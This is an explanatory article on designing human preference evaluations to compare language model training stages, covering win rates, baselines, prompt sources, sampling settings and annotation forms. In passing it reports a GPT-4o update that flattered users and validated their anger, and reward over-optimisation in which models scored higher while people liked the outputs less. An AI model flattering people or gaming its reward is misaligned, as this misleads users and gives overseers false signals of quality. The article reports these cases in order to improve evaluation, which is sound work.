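# Designing human preference evaluations to compare language model training stages

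## What it means to ask people which training stage is better

In a human preference evaluation, people read two responses to the same prompt and say which is better. Language model developers rely on these evaluations because they train a model in stages and need to know whether each stage improved it. To compare two stages, a developer gives the same prompts to the earlier and later checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model, and shows the responses to annotators, who judge them. The result is usually a single percentage, and its meaning depends on which checkpoints, prompts and annotators the developer chose.

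### The stages and what each one changes

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in text from the web, books and code. Lambert's *Lecture 1*, from his course on post-training (all the training after this stage), puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base answered George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answered the same prompt with a full sentence and the dates of Bush's two terms.

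Much of a model's ability to answer a prompt, rather than just continue the text, comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer trains the model on prompts paired with desired responses. The objective is still next-token prediction, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, but the examples now show how to follow an instruction and lay out a reply.

Preference optimisation starts from judgments of which response is better. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a reward model on annotators' choices. The reward model gives each response a score r, and the predicted chance that annotators prefer response 1 to response 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a chance of about 73 percent. The reward model then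 scores the language model's responses, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT checkpoint. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

Both methods use the contrast between a better and a worse response, and the contrast matters. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, reports that further SFT on just the winning responses from its preference data lowered scores on every evaluation task. Running DPO on the same responses paired with worse ones from a weaker model improved the model over its SFT starting point.

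Many developers run preference optimisation several times. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) already described collecting comparisons and training on them as a loop that can continue. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one reason to repeat the collection is that comparisons work best for training when the responses come from the current model or a closely related one. He counts 14 stages of such collection for Llama 2.

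The newest common stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, often called RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). A program checks the model's answer, for example to a maths problem, and the result is the reward. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) uses RLVR because every prompt in its data allowed an unambiguous check, and applies it directly to SFT checkpoints. The order of stages also varies. *Rufus-Air* (2026) puts checkable rewards first and softer, judged rewards later, which shortens the time in which training can raise the score without improving the answers. "The RL stage" therefore means different things in different projects, so an evaluation has to name the two checkpoints it compares.

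Some effects of a training stage are visible in the responses. In *DeReason* (2026), reinforcement learning after SFT shortened high-scoring responses from about 4,200 tokens to 3,000. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compared public checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. After DPO, the model made more factual claims that the evidence supported, and it also refused more often. RLVR then raised the share of its claims that were supported. An annotator who prefers the later response may be reacting to any or all of these changes, and we can't tell which from the choice alone.

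A person who reads one response from each checkpoint cannot notice a loss of variety, because it only shows across many responses. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two lines of models, Think and Instruct, through the same three stages, and found that variety collapsed at SFT in Think and at DPO in Instruct.

### Why people have to judge

A benchmark with fixed answers can be used for much of the evaluation of a stage that trains on maths problems, but a request for help structuring a talk has no answer key. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports 25 human ratings per example in a study of open-ended requests. Annotators often preferred different answers, yet the average ratings of those answers were often similar, so several responses could be about equally good. A benchmark that accepted only one of them would count the others as failures. Benchmarks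 can also test the wrong tasks. Ouyang and colleagues found that public language-processing datasets did not reflect what their customers used the models for.

Summarisation researchers ran into this problem early, when they were training models to imitate human-written reference summaries and scoring the output with ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with the reference. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) instead asked people to compare summaries, trained a reward model on their choices, and trained the summariser to score well on that reward model. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written references 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times larger that had only supervised training. Length explains part of the advantage, because the feedback-trained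 models wrote longer summaries and people tended to prefer those.

Two other findings from that work matter for every later evaluation. ROUGE stopped tracking human judgment as the models improved, which was when developers most needed an automatic measure. The reward model also became unreliable when Stiennon and colleagues optimised against it too hard, and its scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less and less. They discovered this only by asking people again.

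### One judgment, and a win rate

One prompt from Lambert's lecture asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Response A explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones. Response B mentions light and the atmosphere, but its only explanation is "basically just physics". An annotator makes one pairwise comparison by reading the two responses side by side, without model names, and choosing A.

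In the procedure that *Command A* (2025) describes, an annotator sees one prompt and two responses from competing models and first rates each response separately, from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect). The annotator can then mark common types of failure, and finally gives a preference on a five-step scale that runs from "Completion A is much better" to the equivalent for B, with a tie in the middle. Software shuffles the order of the responses so that neither model benefits if annotators tend to favour the first one. A full evaluation uses 800 samples and about 65 annotators. The developers pool strong and slight preferences when they compute the result, and they found that using the full scale did not change the ranking of models. They keep the five steps because these help annotators feel confident in their choices.

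A win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins. Suppose annotators compare stage A with stage B on ten prompts, choose B's response five times and A's three times, and declare two ties. *Command A* counts each tie as half a win for each side, which gives B a win rate of (5 + 0.5 × 2) / 10, or 60 percent, and A a win rate of 40 percent. Under this rule, two equally matched stages would each have a win rate of 50 percent. Other rules for ties give different win rates from the same ten judgments.

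The 60 percent doesn't measure how much better B's responses were, or whether they were any good. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer in preference data is often just the best of those shown, and sometimes all of them are wrong.

### Three uses of the same comparison

Developers and leaderboards use such comparisons for three purposes, and the annotator's screen can look much the same in each. The first is to collect training data for a reward model. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) notes that in open datasets of this kind, the two responses often come from the same model. Such data can show what people like, but not which of two checkpoints is better. The second purpose is to check a training stage, which requires responses from both checkpoints to the same prompts. The third is to rank finished models from many companies, which public sites such as Arena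 (formerly Chatbot Arena) do using whatever prompts their visitors choose to enter.

A result collected for one purpose can mislead when it is used for another. Reusing the reward model to check a stage is convenient because it already exists and takes little compute to score responses. But RLHF trains the language model to do well on exactly that score, so a higher score afterwards is weak evidence of anything else. The over-optimised summaries of 2020 show how far the score can diverge from human preference. *Artificial Hivemind* also reports that reward models often assign clearly different scores to responses that people rate about equally.

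New judgments from real users do not remove the problem if they carry the same bias as the training signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, whose training included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' signals and released the update. It began withdrawing the update within days because the model flattered people and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI later wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and that its release process had no dedicated test for sycophancy. The user tests were probably accurate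 about what those users liked at the time, but they were a poor guide to whether the update was good for people.

A public leaderboard is a poor substitute for a stage check because two finished models from different companies differ in nearly everything, so a higher rank cannot show which stage is responsible for it. Developers also cannot use the leaderboard's scores as a baseline for their own results. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) reports results on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model as the judge, but its protocol differs from the public one. The paper warns that its win rates cannot be compared with those on the leaderboard or in other papers. The same caution applies to evaluations with human judges.

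### The quantity being estimated

Ten judgments, or ten thousand, are a sample. What the developer wants to know is the probability that an annotator prefers a response from stage B to a response from stage A. With x for a prompt, a and b for responses from the two stages, and ≻ for "preferred to", *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines it in essentially this way:

$$\Pr[B \succ A] = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{a \sim A,\; b \sim B}\;\Pr[b \succ a \mid x]$$

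The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The term on the right is the probability that an annotator prefers response b, given one prompt and one pair of responses. A model can answer the same prompt in many ways, so the next step averages that probability over the responses each checkpoint might produce. The last step averages over prompts. The term on the right also depends on who the annotators are and what instructions they receive, which is easy to overlook.

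The result depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose people prefer stage B to stage A in 70 percent of comparisons on writing tasks and 45 percent on maths. With equal numbers of each, stage B's overall win rate is 57.5 percent. If 80 percent of the prompts are maths, the win rate for the same two models is 50 percent, so neither is preferred overall.

The choice of annotators matters just as much. A win rate of 60 percent can mean that everyone leans slightly towards B, or that 60 people in 100 always prefer B and the other 40 always prefer A. In the second case, a panel with the proportions reversed would give B a win rate of only 40 percent. Ouyang and colleagues said that their training fitted the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their own annotators and researchers. Instructions matter too, because an annotator who must check each factual claim and one who must pick the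 more pleasant reply are answering different questions about the same pair. The developer has to fix all three before "Is stage B better?" has an answer.

### Is win rate the only measure that counts?

Zhang and Ranganath claim that a form of win rate is the only evaluation of a model grounded in preference data alone. They start from how such data are produced, with a set of prompts, two competing sources of responses, and preference judgments. The developer chooses the prompts and the sources, but the judgments come from the setting in which the developer collects them.

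They then set two conditions that a score must meet to respect such data. First, for a single prompt with one fixed response from the model and one from its opponent, the score must go up when the probability of preferring the model's response goes up. Second, if 70 percent of the prompts are of one kind and 30 percent of another, the overall score must be the 70/30 average of the two separate scores, and the same must hold for mixtures of the model's responses and of the opponent's. Since any collection of prompts and responses is a mixture of single cases, the score must be an average of h(p), where p is the probability that the model's response is preferred in each case and h is any strictly increasing function. With h(p) = p, this is the ordinary win rate.

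The result excludes some popular measures, such as ranking accuracy, which tests whether a model gives a higher probability to the preferred response in a stored pair than to the rejected one. The model might almost never write either response, so the measure gives weight to cases that rarely occur in use.

A stage aimed at win rate may not raise it. Zhang and Ranganath trained models with a range of such methods, using a model judge in place of people, and on one dataset the win rates over the starting model ran from about 34 to 70 percent. Several of the trained models lost to the checkpoint they came from. How well the optimisation succeeded predicted the outcome better than the choice of objective did. The finished checkpoint is therefore worth testing, whatever the theory behind the stage.

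The theorem is also less restrictive than it sounds, because it leaves the choice of h open. Suppose one model wins 62 percent of the time on every prompt, and another wins 95 percent of the time on half the prompts and 25 percent on the rest. The steady model has the higher ordinary win rate, 62 percent to 60. If h is the log-odds, which gives extra weight to near-certain wins, the uneven model scores much higher. Both scores satisfy the theorem's conditions, so the choice between them must be based on something other than the preference data.

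Evaluators must also choose a baseline model to compare each checkpoint against. The choice would not affect the ranking if each model had a single strength that determined its odds against every other model, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. In that case, if A beat B 60 percent of the time and B beat C 70 percent of the time, A would beat C about 78 percent of the time. Real preferences need not follow this pattern, and two checkpoints can swap ranks when the baseline changes.

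Averaging also hides disagreement. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, criticise leaderboards for forcing people's differing preferences into a single ranking. They examine maximal lotteries, a method from voting theory that makes no assumption about how the preferences fit together, and find that it can still favour models that do very badly on some tasks or for some groups of users. Their version aims for more reliable win rates across the whole range of annotators and returns a set of top models rather than a single winner. For a developer comparing two checkpoints, the simpler remedy is to report the win rate for each kind of prompt and each group of annotators alongside the overall win rate.

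I expect readers to drop the condition "preference data alone" when they repeat the claim, but the claim depends mostly on it. Whether people prefer a response is separate from whether it is true. If an annotator fails to catch a fluent false statement, the response containing it can win the comparison and raise the win rate.

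## Choosing the models, the prompts and the responses to compare

A result that people preferred "SFT + DPO" to "SFT" can come from either of two experiments, which support different claims about DPO. A developer can save the model after SFT, train it further with DPO, and compare the two checkpoints. Alternatively, the developer can train a whole pipeline twice, with and without DPO, and compare the finished models.

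### Successive checkpoints and retrained pipelines

A comparison of successive checkpoints shows what happened when a developer applied one stage to one model. *AD4EDU* (2026), a study of models that write audio descriptions of university lectures, compares DPO checkpoints with the SFT checkpoints they came from. In head-to-head comparisons on 150 lecture moments, DPO did not clearly win. The intervals for SFT's win rate ran from 0.39 to 0.71 in one comparison and from 0.47 to 0.78 in the other, so an even split was plausible in both. The checkpoints came from one random seed, and another training run on the same data could have turned out somewhat better or worse. To make a claim about DPO in general, rather than about two particular checkpoints, a developer has to repeat the training.

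The other design is an ablation, in which researchers retrain the pipeline with one ingredient removed or changed to measure how much it contributes to the finished model. Suppose a pipeline runs SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and people prefer the DPO checkpoint to the SFT checkpoint 65 percent of the time. RLVR might have produced most of that improvement without DPO, in which case the developer could drop DPO and lose little. To find out, the developer would have to train a second pipeline that goes straight from SFT to RLVR and compare the two final models.

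A later stage can also depend on an earlier one. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, tried to skip SFT and run reinforcement learning directly on a pretrained model, but the attempt failed and the model's basic language ability deteriorated severely. Comparing successive checkpoints could not have shown that the next stage needed SFT to work.

If the stage being tested is the last one, the two designs are the same, because removing it leaves the previous checkpoint. The later checkpoint has still had more training as well as a different kind of training. A stricter control uses the extra training for more SFT, much as the Olmo 3 developers did when they ran SFT on only the winning responses from their preference data.

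An ablation also needs everything else to stay the same, which is hard to arrange. In *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, Kutalev and Markoff (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter SFT model with DPO on three different datasets. The first held about 200,000 preference pairs that did not match the kind of responses their model writes. For the second, they filtered a larger pool to about 380,000 pairs that their model could plausibly have written. The third held only 11,000 pairs, all written by the model itself. The three DPO models won 57, 64 and 64 percent of side-by-side comparisons with the SFT checkpoint. But they were also trained for one, two and six passes over their datasets, and the second used a learning rate ten times smaller. The scores favour the second and third recipes over the first, but they don't show how much of the difference came from the data.

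Version numbers can be misleading too, because consecutive versions are not always checkpoints from one training run. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes five RLHF versions of Meta's chat model, V1 to V5, each trained starting from the base model. After V3, the developers also drew training responses from all earlier versions, and after V4 they added a second reinforcement learning method. If people prefer V5 to V3, their preference reflects the combined effect of these changes and the additional preference data.

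Finally, evaluators have to choose which checkpoint represents each stage. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 passes over the data, although the error on held-out examples began to rise after the first pass. The extra passes improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings of the responses. If they had stopped after one pass, their SFT model would have been weaker, and the RLHF model would probably have beaten it by more.

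### Which models to pair

With five models to evaluate, a developer can arrange the comparisons in three ways.

| Layout | Comparisons for five models | Comparisons for n models | What it measures directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model against one baseline | 4, or 5 if the baseline is an outside model | n − 1, or n | Each model's distance from the baseline |
| Each stage against the one before | 4 | n − 1 | The change at each stage |
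| All pairs | 10 | n(n − 1)/2 | Every difference |

If the budget is 1,200 judgments, four comparisons get 300 judgments each and ten get only 120.

Developers with many models usually compare each one with a single baseline. In the human evaluation for *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025), annotators compared several models with GPT-4o on 50 prompts. The paper's own method won 48 percent of its comparisons and lost 40 percent, while a rival method, SELM, won 34 percent and lost 62 percent. The annotators never compared the two methods directly, so the ranking of the two depends on how each did against GPT-4o. With only 50 prompts, each prompt accounts for two percentage points.

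The baseline should be close in strength to the models under test. Suppose two models beat a weak baseline 95 and 97 percent of the time. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the better model would beat the other in about 63 percent of direct comparisons, but their scores against the baseline differ by only two points, so a few careless judgments could reverse their ranking. If the baseline were as strong as the weaker model, the scores would be 50 and about 63 percent.

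All the models also need the same baseline. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) reports win rates, judged by a language model, of about 62 percent for a 1-billion-parameter model and 63 percent for an 8-billion-parameter one. Each model was compared with the SFT model of its own size, and the paper warns against comparing the two figures. The two models improved on their own starting points by similar amounts, but the larger one may write far better responses.

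Comparing each stage with the one before shows where an improvement arose, and developers sometimes get this comparison as a by-product of collecting preference data. Touvron and colleagues sampled responses from both the new and the previous version of their model in the next round of collection. But they also varied the sampling settings during collection, so anyone using such data to compare versions has to separate the effect of the version from that of the settings. And they asked annotators for harder prompts as the project went on, so the later comparisons tested different abilities from the earlier ones.

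A chain of comparisons is a poor way to measure the total change. If each new model beats the previous one 60 percent of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the fifth will beat the first about 84 percent of the time. That prediction includes the sampling error from all four comparisons, and it assumes that people like the same things in each one. A developer who wants to measure the total change should also compare the last model directly with the first.

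Comparing all pairs avoids such assumptions, and it is practical for a small set of models. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) does this for a baseline, an SFT model and an SFT + DPO model. The pairs need not receive equal numbers of judgments. In *RSI Arena* (2026), people vote on models that AI systems have trained, and the main evaluation did not settle the order of the leading models. The researchers then ran a short extra round with NVIDIA Instruct, a model trained by GPT-6 Astra and a model trained by a DeepSeek model. They collected 121 votes, giving half of the comparisons to NVIDIA Instruct and the Astra-trained model and a quarter to each of the other pairs. NVIDIA Instruct won 39 of its 65 comparisons with the Astra-trained model and lost 18. It had 17 wins and 6 losses against the DeepSeek-trained model, which in turn had 18 wins and 10 losses against the Astra-trained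 one. These results fit a single order, with NVIDIA Instruct first and the Astra-trained model last. The researchers could check this only because they had tested every pair, and some of the margins are based on fewer than 30 votes.

### InstructGPT as a template

Many later evaluations follow the one that Ouyang and colleagues designed in 2022 for InstructGPT, the models they trained from OpenAI's GPT-3. They tested five kinds of model:

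- GPT-3 as it came from pretraining
- GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, a prefix of worked examples that leads the model to follow instructions
- SFT models, which they trained on responses written by annotators
- PPO models, which they trained further with RLHF (PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is the reinforcement learning algorithm)
- PPO-ptx models, which they trained in the same way but with some pretraining text mixed in

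Each kind came in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. These 15 models form 105 pairs. The researchers compared each model only with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which they chose because its performance was near the middle of the group. Annotators also scored each response separately on a form. The prompts came from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data.

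Results improved with each training stage. GPT-3 did worst, the few-shot prompt helped it considerably, SFT did better still, and PPO did best. People preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. In direct comparisons between the largest models, they preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85 ± 3 percent of the time, and to GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt 71 ± 4 percent of the time. That difference comes entirely from how the researchers prompted the same pretrained model, which shows how much the baseline's prompt can affect a comparison. Held-out annotators, who had produced none of the training data, gave similar rankings.

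The comparison of PPO with PPO-ptx, which mixes pretraining text into PPO training, is an ablation within the larger study. The added text made little difference to people's preferences, so preference results alone would have given no reason to include it. On public benchmarks, however, it reduced the drops in reading comprehension and translation scores that ordinary PPO training had caused.

The study also lets us check how well win rates against a shared baseline predict the result of a direct comparison. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks, and compared the results with their SFT baseline. InstructGPT beat the baseline 73.4 percent of the time, the FLAN model 29.8 percent and the T0 model 26.8 percent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these figures imply that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model about 87 percent of the time and the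 T0 model about 88 percent. When annotators compared them directly, InstructGPT won 78 ± 4 percent of the time against the FLAN model and 79 ± 4 percent against the T0 model. The baseline results predicted the correct winner but overstated its win rate by about nine points. A developer who plans to publish a claim about two particular models should therefore have people compare those two directly.

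### Where the prompts come from

Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from requests that people had typed for their own purposes. They removed near-duplicates that shared a long opening and kept at most 200 prompts per user, so that a few heavy users could not dominate the set. They also divided the data by user, so that no user's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets. Otherwise, the model could have trained on prompts almost identical to those in the test set.

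Natural traffic still reflects who the users are and which model they are using. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees, so people in the company's networks were overrepresented. The sample also excluded requests from finished products built on the models. Most importantly, the customers had written these prompts for early InstructGPT models, so they tended to phrase them as instructions. A person writing for GPT-3 would more often have written the start of a text for the model to continue.

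The researchers warned that their prompts probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. They left out the version of GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt because these customers had already worded their requests to suit GPT-3. The results did not change significantly, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse. The wording of the prompts is therefore unlikely to explain the main result. A developer comparing two deployed checkpoints can easily run the same check by sampling prompts from the users of each and reporting the two win rates separately.

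When there is no user traffic, or when it leaves out something important, developers have people write the prompts. Before customers were sending many instructions, Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to invent varied tasks, write instructions with several examples, and write prompts for uses that waitlist applicants had described. Writing the prompts lets a developer choose the mix of tasks, which affects the win rate. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues collected more than 4,000 single-turn and multi-turn prompts covering factual questions, writing, language assistance, recommendations and dialogue. They acknowledged that the set had no coding or reasoning prompts. Within the set, ChatGPT did better on language assistance and Llama 2 did better on factual questions.

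An overall win rate can hide a decline on tasks that matter to users. Two of Kutalev and Markoff's DPO models had the same win rate of 64 percent over the SFT checkpoint, but one was slightly worse than the checkpoint on two of the ten task types, while the other was not worse on any. The 57 percent model also got worse on some tasks, which the developers considered unacceptable despite its overall gain.

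### Prompts that an earlier model failed

Developers often keep a file of prompts that the current model answered badly and test the next checkpoint on them. This is a sensible way to check whether a particular fault is fixed, but it cannot show which checkpoint is better overall.

Suppose an old and a new model are equally good. Each fails on 20 out of 100 prompts, including four that both fail. The new model wins the 16 comparisons in which only the old one fails, loses the 16 in which only the new one fails, and ties the other 68. If a tie counts as half a win, the new model's win rate is 50 percent.

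Now suppose the developer keeps only the 20 prompts on which the old model failed. The new model wins 16 comparisons and ties four, for a win rate of 90 percent. It cannot lose, because the developer has discarded every prompt on which the old model succeeded.

Generating fresh responses from both models solves the problem only if the old model's failures were due to chance. In that case, the old model would fail about four of the 20 prompts on the second attempt, and the win rate would return to about 50 percent. If it fails the same prompts every time, perhaps because it lacks the relevant facts, the new model will still win 90 percent. A fairer difficult set would include the failures of both models, which in this example gives 36 prompts, with 16 wins for each model and four ties. The developer could also use the failures of a third, unrelated model.

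The InstructGPT study has a mild version of this effect. Annotators judged the models' answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods from people and models. TruthfulQA includes some questions chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong. On the remaining questions, the PPO models were still significantly more truthful than GPT-3, but the improvement was a couple of percentage points smaller than on the full set.

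Prompts known to cause a failure are suitable for testing whether training has reduced it. Kutalev and Markoff's models sometimes repeated long passages, so they trained one with DPO to stop this. They then ran the checkpoints from before and after DPO on the same prompts, which tended to cause repetition, and the share of responses with repetitions fell from 11.7 to 3.55 percent. The targeted training therefore worked on prompts of this kind. The test does not measure how often ordinary users would notice the improvement, because that depends on how common such prompts are.

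### Generating the responses

The checkpoint responses that annotators judge depend partly on settings the developer chooses after training. The system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message, can have a large effect. In one human evaluation, Touvron and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same system prompt as Llama 2, and the largest Llama 2 model won 36 percent of comparisons. When they removed ChatGPT's system prompt and repeated the evaluation, Llama 2's win rate rose to 44 percent overall and almost 49 percent on single-turn prompts, although neither model had been trained further.

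The maximum response length matters for a similar reason. If the limit is too low, it cuts off answers from whichever model writes longer ones, and people usually mark down an answer that stops in the middle. For comparisons with other open models, the Llama 2 team limited both the conversation and the response to 1,000 tokens to be fair to models with shorter limits. Their own model could handle 4,000, and they acknowledged that the lower limit might hurt it. They also dropped prompts longer than 1,000 tokens from these comparisons, so the limit changed the set of prompts as well as the responses. Against closed models, they used a limit of 2,000 tokens.

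Temperature is harder to set fairly. The higher it is, the more often the model picks a token other than the most likely one. Touvron and colleagues found that the best temperature changed as they trained the model. After RLHF, it was between 1.2 and 1.3 when they sampled 10 to 100 responses to a prompt and kept the one with the highest reward score. A temperature chosen for an SFT checkpoint may therefore not suit the RLHF checkpoint that follows. The finding doesn't show that 1.2 is a good temperature when annotators see only one response from each model, because variety helps when a reward model can discard the bad responses.

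The effect also depends on the type of prompt. The same researchers sampled 25 responses to each of ten creative and ten factual prompts at a range of temperatures. After RLHF, higher temperatures still produced varied answers to creative prompts, but the model increasingly gave the same answer to factual ones. At a high temperature, an SFT checkpoint might therefore make factual errors that the RLHF checkpoint avoids. An annotator who marked down those errors would be judging the RLHF checkpoint's consistency at that temperature, and the difference could shrink at a lower one.

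Developers can reasonably use the same settings for both models or tune them for each one. Equal settings isolate the effect of the change in weights, which suits a test of one training stage. Tuned settings compare each model at its best, which is more useful when the developer is choosing what to release. Tuning is fair only if both models get the same effort and the developer tunes on prompts outside the test. Ouyang and colleagues tuned the prompt for GPT-3. Two of them each spent an hour looking for good prefixes, and the team used the one that the reward model scored highest. If equal and tuned settings give different winners, the developer should report both results.

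The developer must also sample the same number of responses per prompt from both models and choose between them in the same way. Suppose a developer takes one response from the old checkpoint, but samples four from the new one and shows the annotator the best. If the two checkpoints are identical, the best of the five responses will be among the new checkpoint's four 80 percent of the time. A developer who can reliably pick the best response will therefore give the new checkpoint an 80 percent win rate, even though it is no better. Showing a selected response is legitimate if users will also get one, but the win rate then reflects both the model and the selection step.

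### Who wrote the earlier turns

In a multi-turn test, the two models usually answer the last message of an existing conversation. If the old checkpoint wrote the earlier replies, the new one has to continue in a style that may differ from its own, and perhaps deal with a mistake it would not have made. Letting each checkpoint hold its own conversation avoids this, but the user's messages will then differ too, so annotators can no longer compare two responses to the same prompt.

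Touvron and colleagues spread the risk by collecting conversations in four ways. ChatGPT wrote all the replies, Llama 2 wrote them all, the two models took turns, or the annotator picked the better of their two replies at every turn. A developer comparing two checkpoints could do the same and check whether the win rate depends on who wrote the conversation. The researchers noted that judging only the final response remained a weakness, and they suggested asking people to complete a task with a model over several turns and rate the whole experience.

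Single-turn prompts can miss a large change. Early RLHF versions of Llama 2 tended to stop following instructions given at the start of a conversation, such as a request to act as a particular public figure. Llama 2's developers created a training method, Ghost Attention, to correct this and had people test models with and without it. Both followed the instruction every time at the second turn. The model without Ghost Attention followed it 10 percent of the time by the fourth turn and never by the sixth, while the model with it still followed the instruction at turn 20.

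### Before and after reinforcement learning

Zheng and colleagues compared RLHF models directly with the SFT models they came from, using prompts held out of training. Each model generated one response per prompt at a temperature of 0.8, with a limit of 2,048 tokens and a mild repetition penalty. On English prompts that tested whether the model avoids harm, annotators preferred the RLHF model 62 percent of the time and the SFT model 5 percent. On prompts that tested helpfulness, the figures were 44 and 30 percent. If each tie counts as half a win, the RLHF model's win rate was 78.5 percent on the harm prompts and 57 percent on the helpfulness prompts.

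Because every model used the same settings, the RLHF model's lead probably comes from training, but the repetition penalty may have helped some models more than others. If the SFT model was more prone to repetition, as Kutalev and Markoff's was, the penalty would have hidden some of RLHF's improvement.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. People compared a model's responses from before and after reinforcement learning without being told which was which. By majority vote, the trained model won 50.7 percent of the comparisons and lost 8.7 percent, and about 41 percent had no winner. Model judges gave it somewhat more wins, between 56.7 and 62.0 percent.

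The human result is informative because the training used no human preferences. For each prompt, one language model wrote a list of requirements in advance, and another scored the responses against the list and for overall quality. Programs checked fixed rules such as length limits. The model judges may share some preferences with the models that supplied the reward, so the annotators provide a more independent check. However, Weng and colleagues describe their human evaluation as small, and the annotators were not experts, so they could have missed errors that only a specialist would notice. Their loss rate of 8.7 percent is lower than the 30 percent loss rate on helpfulness in the 2023 study, but this doesn't show that their method works better, because the two studies started from different models and used different prompts.

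## What annotators are asked to judge

The same two responses can give different results depending on what the developer asks annotators to do. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and both checkpoints wrongly answer Sydney, but one adds a friendly sentence about the opera house. An annotator who has to pick a winner will probably pick the friendlier response. If the annotator instead scores each response from 1 to 7, both will get low scores, and the developer will see that both checkpoints failed.

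Developers mostly use seven kinds of form, often several at once:

| Form | Question to the annotator | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Which response is better? | A; B |
| Choice with a tie | Which response is better? | A; B; tie |
| Choice with two kinds of tie | Which response is better? | A; B; both good; both bad |
| Graded preference | Which response is better, and by how much? | Steps from "A is much better" to "B is much better" |
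| Score | How good is this response overall? | 1 (worst) to 7 (best) |
| Ranking | What is the order of these responses, from best to worst? | A rank for each response |
| Separate criteria | Does this response make up facts? Does it give harmful advice? | Yes or no for each, or a short scale |

### Choosing between two responses

A forced choice makes annotators name a winner even when the responses are equally good. This need not distort the win rate. Suppose annotators see 100 pairs, prefer stage B in 45 and stage A in 15, and have no preference in the other 40. If they split those 40 evenly, B wins 65 percent, the same as if they declared 40 ties and each tie counted as half a win. But guessing on 40 pairs adds noise, typically about three percentage points in either direction. A forced choice also gives annotators' habits more influence. If they decide those 40 pairs by picking the longer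 response, and B's is longer in 30 of them, B's win rate rises to 75 percent.

Some developers still rule out ties. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) ruled them out when collecting data to train reward models, so that annotators would look closely at small differences instead of staying neutral.

A tie option spares annotators from guessing, but it can hide failures that both responses share. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 models in ten Indian languages. Annotators chose the first response, the second, or a tie, which covered pairs that were equally good and pairs that were equally bad. Two correct answers of "Canberra" and two wrong answers of "Sydney" would therefore both be recorded as ties. Even when both responses contained made-up information, annotators picked a winner 53 percent of the time.

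*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) separates the two kinds of tie. Three annotators judged 100 pairs of reasoning paths, the written steps by which a model reaches an answer, and all three agreed on 70 of them. Two annotators marked 30 pairs as equally bad, while the third marked only 18 and named more winners than either of the others. People evidently differ on how bad both paths must be before they decline to pick a winner. The instructions should therefore set a threshold, for example that a response fails if the user would have to ask again.

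A graded preference, such as the five-point scale in *Command A*, also records how much better one response is than the other. Lambert also describes an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so rules out ties. Wang and colleagues used a six-point scale, from "Response 1 is much better than Response 2" to the reverse, and a seventh option, "Neither response is valid", for pairs so bad that choosing a winner would be pointless. They excluded those pairs from their training data. A developer comparing two stages should count them to measure how often neither stage produced a usable answer.

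Graded preference ratings are hard to average because annotators differ in what they mean by "much better". Suppose stage A wins six comparisons slightly, for one point each, and stage B wins three by a wide margin, for three points each. B leads by nine points to six, although annotators preferred A in two-thirds of the comparisons. Ranking B higher may be right if it avoids serious errors, but its lead could also come from one annotator who tends to choose the ends of the scale.

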